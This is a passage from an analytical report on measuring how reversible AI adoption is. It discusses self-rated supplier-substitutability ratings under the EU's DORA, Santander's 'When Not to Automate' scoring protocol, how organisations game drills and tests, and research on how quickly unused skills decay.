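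After the Pentagon lost Claude, Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, and that the main remedy was to have several. Having several would have made the months after February much easier. But one official with access to the new models told Vincent that staff could not bring in a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, which is reasonable. Under that rule, though, staff get less practice at working without AI, even as each new model makes it easier to replace a supplier.

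A second supplier helps only if it is still available when the first is withdrawn. An export order could cover several companies' models. If a large supplier failed, all of its customers would compete for the remaining suppliers' computing capacity.

An insurer could use two separate drills to measure how well it can change supplier and how well it can work without AI. On one day it sends 1,000 claims through its second supplier, and 970 come back correct and on time. On another day it switches off every model, and its ten handlers settle 120 of 1,000 claims. The insurer should report 97 per cent for changing supplier and 12 per cent for working without AI. Ratings of how easily a firm could replace a supplier, such as those that EU financial firms enter in a register, cover only the change of supplier.

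## Scores that organisations give themselves

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union law on managing technology risks, has required banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For the more important services, firms also rate how hard it would be to replace the supplier or bring the service in-house. These ratings are declared measures, because a firm can enter all of them without switching anything off.

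### What firms enter in the register

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) contains the official template. About nine of its entries bear on reversibility:

| Entry | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How replaceable the supplier is | Not substitutable; highly complex; medium complexity; easily substitutable |
| Why it is hard to replace (for the first two answers above) | Too few real alternatives; difficult migration; both |
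| Whether an exit plan exists | Yes; no |
| Whether the firm could take the service back in-house | Easy; difficult; highly complex |
| Effect of stopping the service | Low; medium; high; not assessed |
| Whether the firm has identified other suppliers | Yes; no; not assessed |
| How much the function relies on the service | Not significant; low; material; full |
| Notice that each side must give | Number of days |
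| Target time for restoring the function | Number of hours |

All but the last are required only for services that support a "critical or important" function, and each firm decides which of its functions qualify.

Firms also write their own definitions of several answers, including "easily substitutable", "difficult" and "high", and enter them in a separate part of the register. One bank might call a supplier easily substitutable if it could switch within six weeks, while another allows six months. A supervisor can read a single bank's definitions and make allowances, but a count across a thousand firms combines answers that mean different things. Answers on the reliance scale are easier to compare because the regulation defines the main ones. "Full reliance", for example, means that a disruption would interrupt or damage the function immediately, severely and for a long time.

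Firms report their target time for restoring the function in hours. A firm enters 1 if its target is under an hour and 0 if it has no target, so averaging the entries would count firms without a target as the fastest. Even a correct entry is only a target, and the firm may never have restored the function in that time.

The template has no entry for how long an exit would take. This matters because a notice period can look long enough when it isn't. In the switching example in the previous section, approval of the new model alone took three months, which would use up a 90-day notice period before the new model had handled any tasks. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* similarly argues that a statement that an exit plan exists means very little until somebody has compared the plan with the contract, the systems to be rebuilt and the time available.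 A separate EU regulation does require firms to review and test their exit plans, but the register allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

An organisation can also bring a service back in-house without returning the work to people. Suppose the insurer with a second AI supplier could also run a freely available model on its own computers. It could then truthfully enter that the service is "easily substitutable" and "easy" to take back, and that it has an exit plan and an identified alternative. Those are the best answers the template allows, but no entry covers whether staff can do the work by hand.

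A supervisor also cannot easily pick out the AI contracts. The template lists 19 types of service, such as data analysis and cloud software, but AI is not one of them. The supervisor would have to search for the names of AI companies among the suppliers and, for critical functions, among their subcontractors.

### From 6.5 per cent to 94 per cent

The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities ran a voluntary trial of the register in 2024. Only 6.5 per cent of the almost 1,000 registers they analysed passed all 116 data quality checks, although half of the others failed fewer than five.

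The results have improved since then, at least in the Netherlands. *DORA-update 7* (2026), from the Dutch financial markets supervisor AFM, reports that the European Banking Authority accepted 40 per cent of the registers that AFM's firms submitted in 2025 and 94 per cent in 2026. AFM thinks this is partly because firms understood the task better the second time, and it saw many of them hire outside help with the file format and filling in the register. In 2026, firms could also correct and resubmit a register as often as they needed. The trial covered different firms under different conditions, so the three percentages do not form a single trend.

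They also reveal little about whether the ratings are right. A data check that finds missing answers and invalid company numbers cannot detect that a bank has entered "easy" for a service it could not bring back in a year. AFM's update gives no figures on how firms rated their suppliers or their own chances of taking services back. According to the update, firms reported 65 major technology incidents in 2025, fewer than AFM expected, which is a sign that they may leave out bad news about themselves or fail to notice it.

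The European authorities have already used the register for a different purpose, to designate 19 technology suppliers as critical. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, explains that "critical" in DORA means that a significant part of the European financial sector depends on the supplier. For this, the authorities mainly needed to know who buys what from whom. A firm can copy that information from its contracts, so it is probably much more reliable than a judgement about how easily the firm could leave a supplier.

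### A score for every job

The register describes contracts that already exist, while *When Not to Automate*, a protocol from Santander's AI Lab, is meant for the earlier decision of whether to hand a job to AI at all. The lab published it as research in July 2026, and its settings are not official bank policy. An assessor fills in 40 fields about a job, 29 of which go into the scores, and a fixed calculation turns them into a decision.

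Three of the scores bear on reversibility. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more risk from automating the job. The first is tacit-knowledge erosion:

$$\text{TKE} = 0.4\,(1 - \kappa) + 0.3\,\text{IR} + 0.3\,\text{CM}$$

Here $\kappa$ is how much of the job's judgement can be written down. IR (irreversibility) rises with the experience and training the job needs, and is higher when only a few people have the knowledge. CM (criticality) rises with the harm an error would do and with the number of other tasks that depend on the job.

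Resilience reduction is

$$\text{RR} = 0.35\,\text{RC} + 0.35\,\text{AD} + 0.30\,\text{CR},$$

where RC (recovery) depends on whether a manual backup exists and how long the organisation can tolerate an interruption. AD covers whether the people in the job detect new kinds of threat, and how many cases go to a human for a decision. CR is the number of automated systems that depend on the job, divided by five and capped at 1.

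The third score, regulatory exposure, is

$$\text{RE} = 0.4\,\text{CQ} + 0.4\,\text{JU} + 0.2\,\text{RV}.$$

CQ is higher for jobs that affect customers, involve credit decisions or use sensitive data. JU reflects the number of audit bodies, past sanctions and whether the law requires human review, multiplied by a country factor between 0.8 and 1.2. RV is the cost of restoring human oversight, as a fraction of €500,000.

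A fourth score, for the trust that customers and staff place in a human in the role, works in the same way. The assessor checks the results in this order and stops at the first failure:

| Check | To pass | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of automation | At least 15% | People keep the job |
| Tacit-knowledge erosion | Below 0.70 | People keep the job |
| Resilience reduction | Below 0.70 | People keep the job |
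| Regulatory exposure | Below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | Below 0.70 | AI helps and a person decides |
| Composite | Below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

The composite is a weighted average of the scores for tacit knowledge (0.30), resilience (0.25), regulation (0.30) and trust (0.15). It is meant to catch jobs that pass every check narrowly. A job that scores 0.65 on all four also has a composite of 0.65, so a person has to supervise the AI.

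However, averaging weakens this protection. A back-office job could score 0.69 for both tacit knowledge and resilience, but only 0.07 and 0.13 on the other two measures because it has little to do with customers or regulators. Those two low scores are the ones the paper gives for invoice entry. The composite is 0.42, so the job goes to AI without supervision, although it came within 0.01 of failing both checks meant to prevent irreversible damage. The paper claims that the 0.60 limit flags jobs with two borderline scores, but for two scores of 0.69, that is true only if the other two average at least about 0.49.

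### A backup that nobody has tried

One of the paper's examples is a loan-approval job with no manual backup. The bank can tolerate a 24-hour interruption, the staff do not detect new kinds of threat, 20 per cent of cases go to a human for a decision, and three automated systems depend on the job. The components are 0.64, 0.58 and 0.60, so

$$\text{RR} = 0.35 \times 0.64 + 0.35 \times 0.58 + 0.30 \times 0.60 \approx 0.61.$$

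If the assessor changes "manual backup exists" from no to yes, the recovery component falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and the score to 0.51. Nobody has to try the backup or name the people who would run it. The Finnish accounting firm could have answered yes in 2015 because it had qualified accountants and Excel.

The same answer lowers the resilience score of any job by 0.10, which can be most of the gap between the score and the limit. Sorting out failures in live computer systems, another of the paper's examples, scores 0.82, so people keep the job. With a backup it would score 0.72. If the assessor also listed four dependent systems instead of five, it would score 0.66 and pass. The paper tests higher limits and finds that they could rise by at least 14 per cent without changing its decisions to withhold jobs from full automation. It does not test the effect of mistakes in the entries, which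 seem the more likely problem.

One part of the resilience score appears to be backwards. A job scores about 0.17 lower if its staff detect new kinds of threat. If the staff at the bank in the loan example did this, the score would fall from 0.61 to 0.44, and replacing them would look safer. Yet the paper argues that AI tends to fail in unfamiliar conditions and that people protect against this, which implies that a bank should be slowest to replace the staff who notice new threats.

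### What the cost of going back counts for

The cost of bringing back human oversight makes up a fifth of regulatory exposure, which has a weight of 0.30 in the composite. This cost can therefore add at most $0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.06$ to the composite. A cost of €200,000 adds 0.024, and any cost of €500,000 or more, even €50 million, adds the full 0.06.

The cost of reversal often doesn't change the decision either. A British loan-approval job in the paper has a reversal cost of €200,000 and scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure. It would score 0.77 if reversal were free and 0.97 if it cost €500,000 or more. All three scores are above 0.70, so the AI does the work under supervision in every case.

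Reverting also takes more than oversight. Hiring two people to review an AI's loan decisions costs far less than rebuilding the department that used to make them. If the claims office in the earlier example halved or doubled its €1.76 million cost to revert, its score would stay the same.

### Automation density

A process can lose its last human step through a series of decisions that each looked safe. To catch this, the paper defines an automation density, which is the share of a process's working time that belongs to fully automated tasks:

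$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the average time that task $i$ takes, and $a_i$ is 1 if the protocol's decision was to automate the task fully and 0 otherwise. A density of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless the law requires human review of at least one of the remaining tasks.

The paper's example is a loan process with five equally long tasks: digitising documents, verifying identity, fetching credit records, assessing the loan and generating the offer. If AI does all five without supervision, the density is 1.00, which triggers a warning. If a person supervises the assessment because the law requires it, the density is 0.80, which does not trigger one.

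The exception assumes that the reviewer could take over from the AI. But a reviewer who has approved AI assessments for five years may no longer be able to make one alone. The Finnish accountants could be legally responsible for their tax reports, and they still filed reports they couldn't explain. A legal duty keeps a person in the process, but the bank would need to test how well that person makes assessments without the AI to know whether it could stop using the AI.

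Supervised tasks also count as zero in the density. If two of the five tasks had a supervisor, the density would be 0.60 and there would be no warning, with or without a legal duty, even though the AI would still be doing all five. The density is a count of past decisions, although the paper describes it as how much of a process an organisation can no longer run by hand. It would be the same on the day after automation, when everyone remembers the work, as ten years later.

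### Assumed change from year to year

To account for time, the protocol has the assessor adjust each score by a fixed amount per year and look at the result one, three and five years ahead. Tacit-knowledge erosion rises by 0.03 a year because people get less practice on routine cases. Regulatory exposure rises by 0.05 a year as more countries require human oversight. Resilience reduction falls by 0.02 a year, and trust does not change. The lab's software does not yet make these projections.

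Some jobs pass at first and fail later. One of the paper's examples, a senior job that needs five years of experience, scores 0.56 for tacit-knowledge erosion now and would score 0.71 after five years, so the bank would approve automation today on condition that it reconsiders by then. This is a sensible precaution, but the rise is an assumption and would be the same whether the bank trained its staff every month or dismissed them all.

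The yearly fall in resilience risk is harder to defend. The paper gives two reasons for it, that AI will become more reliable and that manual procedures help if somebody actively maintains them. The assumed fall lowers the loan-approval job's score from 0.61 to 0.51 in five years, as much as if the bank had set up a backup. But the case of the Finnish accounting firm and Gan and Gan's model both suggest that people practise less as a system becomes more reliable, so each interruption may well do more harm even though interruptions are rarer.

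Filling in the form again every year would not measure the loss of knowledge directly either. Most of the tacit-knowledge score describes how much expertise a job requires, so the score is a better guide to how much knowledge an organisation could lose than to how much it has lost. Five years after a bank automated loan assessment, for example, the work would still require as much experience as before, even if nobody at the bank had it.

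### The paper's own list of limits

*When Not to Automate* discloses most of its weaknesses. The lab's staff agreed on the weights, limits and yearly changes among themselves in early 2026, drawing on earlier research, and did not fit them to data. A study comparing the scores with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. According to the paper, proper validation would take several institutions and at least five years. The settings are for financial services, and a hospital or public office would need different ones.

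Nobody has measured whether two assessors would give the same job the same ratings. The calculation is deterministic and uses no language model, so identical entries always lead to the same decision, but many of the entries are opinions. In the paper, senior architects' review of software designs scores 0.80 for tacit-knowledge erosion, and people keep that job. A second assessor could just as honestly rate its documentation two grades higher and its need for expert judgement one grade lower, and think that the knowledge is spread among enough people. The score would then fall to 0.67 and the job would pass.

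The last limitation the paper lists is that an institution could adjust the settings until the protocol approved the cuts it already wanted. The paper offers three safeguards. The financial-services settings serve as a baseline for comparison, every change to a weight or limit has a date and an approver's signature, and the validation study should eventually show which results are out of line with experience. These would expose a bank that quietly raised a limit from 0.70 to 0.85. They are much weaker against a wrong entry, such as "manual backup exists: yes" when there is no backup, because it doesn't change the settings. The record does show what somebody entered, so an auditor could ask to see the backup.

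### What declared measures are good for

Declared measures are quick enough to cover everything. A bank with 500 kinds of job that spent two hours on each form would need 1,000 hours, a little over half a year of one person's time. Testing ten people in each job for a single day without AI would take 40,000 hours. A bank will never do that much testing, but it can score every job, and may identify some that nobody had thought about.

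They can also reveal risks that no single firm could find by testing itself. A bank might be able to switch to its second supplier in an afternoon, but not know that 200 other banks plan to switch to the same one. BaFin uses the outsourcing data that firms report to look for this kind of dependence on individual suppliers. Such comparisons require every firm to fill in the same form, and it helps if the form doesn't change from year to year. BaFin's *Information Einreichungsperiode Informationsregister 2026* (2026), a notice to firms about that year's submissions, confirms that the European authorities made no technical changes to the data format and requires all entries to describe the situation on 31 December 2025.

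Supervisors can partly make up for the weakness of individual answers by comparing them. Suppose 40 insurers use the same supplier for the same service, and 36 rate it highly complex to replace while four rate it easy. The four may have prepared better, defined "easy" differently or never looked into it, and a supervisor can ask them which. Some answers within a single register also seem to conflict, as when a firm calls a supplier "easily substitutable" but has identified no alternative. Supervisors can search every register for such conflicts by computer with very little effort, then ask those firms to run a drill.

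## Which measures can be gamed

Firms can game both forms and drills. If a supervisor asks for a drill, a firm can put its best people on the drill team, which is almost as easy as ticking "yes" on a form. Measures differ in how easily someone can raise the score without making the work easier to take back from the AI, and in how hard this is to prevent.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists ran into this problem in monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". He later recalled in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that statistical relationships once useful for prediction broke down, and that the breakdown seemed worst for those that policymakers had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked,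 as a throwaway joke, that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion about social statistics such as crime rates and test results. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

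El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a score higher does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common very large gaps between the score and the goal are. If claims handlers rehearse the same drill ten times, the last few rehearsals probably only waste time. But if those rehearsals replace practice on difficult injury claims, drill results improve while the office becomes less able to manage without AI.

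### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which pursuing a score can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial kind requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure.

Regressional failure occurs when high scores are partly due to luck. Suppose a bank tests the unaided task share of its departments. The true shares average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds an error with the same standard deviation to each score. A department that scores 80 per cent has, on average, a true share of 70 per cent. If the bank lets its top scorers stop practising, it will pick some of them because they were lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids this completely, though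 a more precise test reduces it. With four times as many test tasks, the error would halve, and a department that scored 80 per cent would have an expected true share of 76 per cent.

Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores does not hold for unusual ones. Among teams that work without AI for 20 to 60 hours a quarter, those with more hours may well be more skilled. But a bank that looks for the team with the most hours could choose one that spends 200 hours on simple letters that nobody bothered to automate.

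In causal failure, somebody changes the score without changing what made it informative. For example, offices with up-to-date manuals may recover quickly because they employ people who know the work and also keep the manuals current. If head office updates everyone's manuals, even in good faith, the other offices will still lack those people.

Adversarial failure involves someone with their own reasons to change the score. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the (possibly untrue) story that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. If a bank paid its departments for every procedure someone could still do by hand, a department might split one easy procedure into five.

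### Who gains from a wrong score

Managers usually want the reversibility score to be high. If an insurer has saved a lot of money by cutting its claims staff from 50 to ten, the manager who proposed the cut may also be the one who estimates how long it would take to revert, and a short estimate makes the cut look safe.

Suppliers want to look easy to leave while they are selling, because buyers worry about lock-in. A supplier can offer free data export without mentioning the prompts and tests the customer would have to rewrite. A rival hoping to win the contract also has a reason to make switching look easy. It might lend the customer three engineers for a trial switch who would not be available if every customer had to switch at once.

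Staff may have reasons to raise or lower a score. A claims handler who fears a bad mark might secretly use AI in a test that forbids it. A programmer who likes working with AI might make the work look impossible without it. An expert who wants to seem indispensable can leave the manual vague or insist that nobody could write the job down, which makes the organisation look more dependent on that person than it is. A low score therefore needs checking too, especially if it supports a request for money or more staff.

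### The cheapest way to raise each score

The easiest way to game an estimated time to revert is to change one assumption. The claims office's estimate of eight months was based on hiring eight people a month. If its manager enters 20 instead, the estimate drops to five months, and nobody can prove the figure wrong until the office has to hire.

A drill is harder to fake, but people have done it. Guards at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which makes parts for American nuclear weapons, practise against mock attackers. Before a test on 26 June 2003, computer simulations predicted that the guards would clearly lose two of the four attacks. They won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two participants had watched the simulations the day before.

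The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had replaced less prepared guards with the best ones, kept extra armed guards on standby, and parked trucks where the defenders could use them as cover. They also said some guards had put batteries in backwards or smeared mud on the sensors that recorded simulated gunshots. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees named by witnesses denied passing on secret information.

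Commercial nuclear plants had a milder version of the same problem. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed reports on 80 mock attacks and criticised the exercises partly because plants used more defenders than on a normal day. The regulator replied that the issues in the report were relatively minor. A claims office could similarly prepare for a drill by cancelling leave that week and clearing its backlog the day before.

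Written tests are easier to fake because one person can copy the answers for everyone, as the officers at Malmstrom did. It also happened at Y-12. Inspectors came in August 2012 to test the guards after a security breach in July, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). Associated Press' *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that the questions had already spread widely among the guards. A test with planted errors has the same weakness. If the assessor always plants wrong dates and swapped digits, staff will learn to look for those errors.

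The easiest way to raise the unaided task share is to leave hard tasks out of the test. The payments company's programmers scored 40 per cent by importance because they could do the 80 small changes without AI but none of the 20 payment changes, which each count six times as much. If their manager says half of the payment changes are too urgent to use in a test, the share rises to $80/(80 + 10 \times 6) = 57$ per cent. METR's developers biased their sample in much the same way when they held back tasks, although they had no incentive to raise a score.

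Document counts and declared measures take hardly any effort to game, since an AI can write the manuals and a firm can tick a box for an exit plan or a manual backup that nobody has tried. A trial with a second supplier is better evidence, unless the firm sends that supplier only the simplest claims.

### What surprise adds

An obvious remedy is to test people without warning. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them unannounced, usually for about a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patient outcomes for 244,787 Medicare admissions during inspection weeks with those for about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

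Of the patients who arrived during an inspection, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those who arrived in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. If the inspections caused this gap, they prevented roughly 290 deaths in this group. The effect was larger in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The researchers could not say what the staff did differently. Infections, deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital and several other outcomes did not change significantly.

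In the Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compares hospital staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. Even an unannounced inspector sees how people behave when they are being watched. Mortality rose again after the inspectors left, so the inspection week was not representative of the year.

If an office lost its AI in a surprise drill, its staff would know within minutes that something unusual was happening, and they could try harder straight away. But they could not relearn a forgotten calculation in that time. A surprise drill is therefore much better evidence of what people can do than of how carefully they normally work.

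Surprise may not make a difference at all. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested this in 23 Danish public hospitals. Every hospital received a date and expected the inspectors then. The inspectors kept to the date at 11 hospitals, chosen at random, and came about three months early at the other 12. The hospitals inspected on the expected date met 96.5 per cent of the standards and those inspected early met 96.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

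Unusually, however, the hospitals in this trial knew that the results would stay private and could not affect their accreditation, so they had little reason to prepare. The confidence interval is also consistent with surprise visits finding up to 2.5 percentage points more failures, a large increase on the 3.5 per cent that inspectors found on announced visits.

Other evidence suggests that advance notice matters when an inspection's result has consequences. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* describes a hospital whose performance rose steeply before an inspection and dropped immediately afterwards. Ehlers and colleagues cite an Australian pilot study indicating that more organisations would fail if inspections came at short notice. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that Australia has since made short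 notice, such as 48 hours, compulsory for hospital assessments.

A test can also be built into ordinary work so that people do not know they are taking it. Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014), in *Unannounced standardized patients*, sent trained actors into clinics as patients to assess the care the actors received. Planting errors in an accountant's normal files would work similarly. A manager cannot hide that the AI is off, but can avoid saying whether the cause is a drill or a fault. Staff may resent being tested this way when they find out, and such tests would be irresponsible wherever a false emergency could hurt someone.

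### Making a false score expensive

Random selection is probably the cheapest protection. Suppose an office has 20 claims handlers, 10 of whom can still work without AI. A manager who picks five people for a drill can choose only capable ones and report a perfect result. If an outsider draws the names at random, the chance that all five are capable is about 1.6 per cent. The contractor at Y-12 introduced a similar rule after its own trouble with stand-by guards. Someone records where all the guards are at a given moment, and the exercise starts from those positions.

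Random checks can also encourage honest answers to questionnaires. Suppose a bank has rated 500 jobs and falsely claims a working manual backup for 40 of them. An auditor who picks 20 of the 500 at random and asks to see each backup in use has about an 82 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. The bank does not know which 20 the auditor will choose, so it has a reason to answer truthfully for all 500.

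Whoever scores a test should gain nothing from the result. At Y-12, one contractor helped plan the exercises and supplied the guards who took part, and part of its fee depended on an evaluation of its performance. The inspectors asked the government to consider whether one company should do both. But outside scorers may not know the work well enough to recognise a poor result. One solution is to have experts from another branch mark the cases without knowing who handled them.

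Counting what people achieve instead of the hours they put in also helps, as does pairing each count with a second one that gets worse if someone cheats on the first. A drill that counts only settled claims rewards handlers who approve everything, because approving a claim is the quickest way to settle it. If a reviewer also checks a random sample of the payments, approving everything lowers the score on that check. The unaided task share pairs naturally with the number of tasks that staff or managers left out.

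| Measure | What it captures | Cheapest fake | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated time and cost to revert | The planned route back to normal service | Assume faster hiring | An outsider takes the hiring rate from past records | A few days of an auditor's time |
| Switch-off drill | How current staff cope for a few days | Choose the best team | Surprise date and whoever is on duty | About 2,500 late claims in a three-day drill at the claims office |
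| Test with planted errors | Whether staff find errors without the checker | Pass on the answers | New cases, outside scoring, a count of false alarms | Preparing 200 or more cases each time |
| Unaided task share | How much of the work staff can still do | Leave out hard tasks | Random draw, with a range for missing tasks | About 2 per cent of working time |
| Practice hours | Recent contact with the work | Log hours on easy cases | Random assignment of cases, plus a test | Slower work during those hours |
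| Number of manuals | What people or an AI have written down | Have an AI write more | A newcomer does the job from the manual | Two people for a day per manual |
| Declared switching cost | How hard the firm thinks it is to change supplier | Write an exit plan and never try it | Send a random day's work to a second supplier | A second contract and a check of the results |
| Self-rated form | What the organisation believes or wants others to believe | Tick a better answer | Test a random sample of answers | 20 tests for 500 entries |

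Most of the remedies require someone to do the job. An insurer cannot test how fast it could hire people that way, so the estimated time to revert remains one of the easiest figures to manipulate, even though it is the figure managers and regulators most want.

### When the test costs too much

The main objection to hard tests is that organisations will not put up with them. One exercise at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000. *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* (2003) says the NRC gives plants advance notice for safety reasons and because each plant needs a second set of guards to protect it while the first takes part. Danish doctors complained that preparing for inspections took time away from patients. Staff who object strongly enough can refuse to take part or quietly sabotage the test.

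Tests may disrupt work less than people fear. In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), Jena calls an inspection "an enormous fire drill" and says the distraction could have made patients worse off, yet fewer died during inspections. But inspectors leave the hospital's equipment in place. Switching off an AI that handles most of the work would be much more disruptive, so a hospital or insurer would have to start with a small random group and keep the system running for everyone else.

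Another reply is to lower the stakes. If nobody loses a bonus, a licence or a contract over a bad result, people have less reason to cheat, and the organisation can manage with cheaper tests. The Danish trial offers weak support for this view. Hospitals that had nothing to lose did about equally well with and without warning, but the trial had no comparison group with something at stake.

Low stakes cause a different error, because people who know that a test doesn't matter may not try and so look less capable than they are. Managers can also ignore a bad result that has no consequences. A regulator deciding whether a hospital may rely on AI cannot promise to disregard what it learns, but it could treat honest failure more leniently than cheating. For example, it might let a hospital fail its first drill without a penalty if the hospital then trains its staff and tries again, but fine a hospital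 that picked its own team or leaked the cases.

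## Tracking the measures over years

Even a score that nobody has gamed can mislead when compared with one from five years earlier, because over that time staff leave, some tasks disappear, the number of cases grows and the supplier replaces the AI several times. If the unaided task share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the organisation has to find out whether its people can do less or whether the test now covers different people and work.

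### Testing before the AI arrives

The measurement from before the deployment is the easiest to miss. Fan calls a person's unaided ability at the start $K_0$ and their unaided ability after a period of using AI $K_1$, so the change to look for is $K_1 - K_0$. An organisation that starts testing only after installing the AI can't calculate this change because it never measured $K_0$.

A baseline should record accuracy, speed and the number of cases each person handles, on the kinds of task that later tests will use. The best time to take it is when managers first discuss buying an AI system, before people stop investing in skills they expect to lose.

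An organisation that missed this chance may find old records of how many cases each person handled and how many came back with errors. It can also compare itself with a branch that does not have the AI yet, ideally one it chose at random to wait.

### Keeping the test the same while the work changes

Anchor tasks are a fixed set of cases that an assessor keeps for tests of staff working without the AI. The claims office could set aside 200 correctly settled claims before it installs the AI, then draw 20 at random each year. The set would last ten years without a repeat, and the tests would differ in difficulty only by chance. Someone outside the office should hold the claims, because a handler who has seen one before may remember the answer.

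Changes in the law will make some of the old claims obsolete. The assessor can replace those claims and test staff on both the old and new sets for one year so that the scores can be compared. If staff score 70 per cent on the old set and 60 per cent on the new one in the overlap year, then 57 per cent on the new set a year later is a fall of three points. Without the overlap, the assessor would compare 57 with 70 and see a fall of 13 points. When a task disappears because nobody needs it any more, the assessor should recalculate earlier years without it.

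AI can also lower the cost of work so much that its volume grows beyond what any staff could handle. For example, a bank whose clerks used to check one payment in 500 may now have an AI check them all. Measured at today's volume, reverting to clerks looks impossible, however capable they are. The bank can restate the service level as the number of checks it needs to operate safely, and report against that level every year.

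New AI versions affect any measure that involves the AI's output, such as how often staff correct it. For these measures, the organisation should record the version each time and run the old and new versions on the same cases before it switches. A test that staff take without AI is unaffected, provided its time limits still come from the original manual work.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that retested people after they had learned a task and stopped practising it, and measured the loss of skill in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation takes a person from the middle of a newly trained group to about the 16th percentile.

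| Time without practice | Average loss | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | None | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| Over a year | 1.27 | 3 |

The losses are large but do not grow steadily with time, probably because the studies used different tasks. The figure for gaps of over a year is especially unreliable because it comes from three results and the paper's own summary gives it as 1.4. Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), which matters for office work.

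A much larger analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, estimated these losses, again in standard deviations:

| Time without use | Loss of accuracy | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 0.90 |
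| 24 months | 2.12 | 1.66 |

Tatel and his adviser, Phillip Ackerman, published the work as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 457 reports. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

Results vary widely around these averages, and the length of the gap explains only about 14 per cent of the differences in accuracy. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task. This variation is a reason to distrust a fixed yearly adjustment like the one in Santander's protocol. Nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a week and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year, so extending the trend to five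 years would be guesswork.

Neither analysis fits a claims handler with 20 years' experience who still reads the AI's decisions every day. That handler probably forgets more slowly than someone who has just finished a course. The people in these studies are much more like a colleague who learned the manual method in a two-week course and never used it.

### How often to test

If the AI has taken over a task completely, a first test after about six months seems sensible, since recently trained people may have lost half their gains in accuracy by then. Yearly tests may be enough for tasks that staff still do by hand every week.

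A small office cannot learn much from frequent tests, though. Suppose ten people take two tests and their individual changes vary by about one standard deviation. Their average score must then fall by 0.63 standard deviations before the drop exceeds twice its standard error. At a loss of 0.08 a month, that takes eight months, by which time the recently trained may have lost more than half their gains. A department of 40 could detect the same rate of loss in four months. The smaller office would do better to schedule regular unaided practice from the start than to wait for a test to detect a loss.

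Taking a test also gives people practice. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that studies have to separate what people retained from what they relearned during the tests. If the same five handlers take every test, their scores may stay steady while their colleagues' skills fade, so a large office should test different people each time.

### A year with a radiotherapy team

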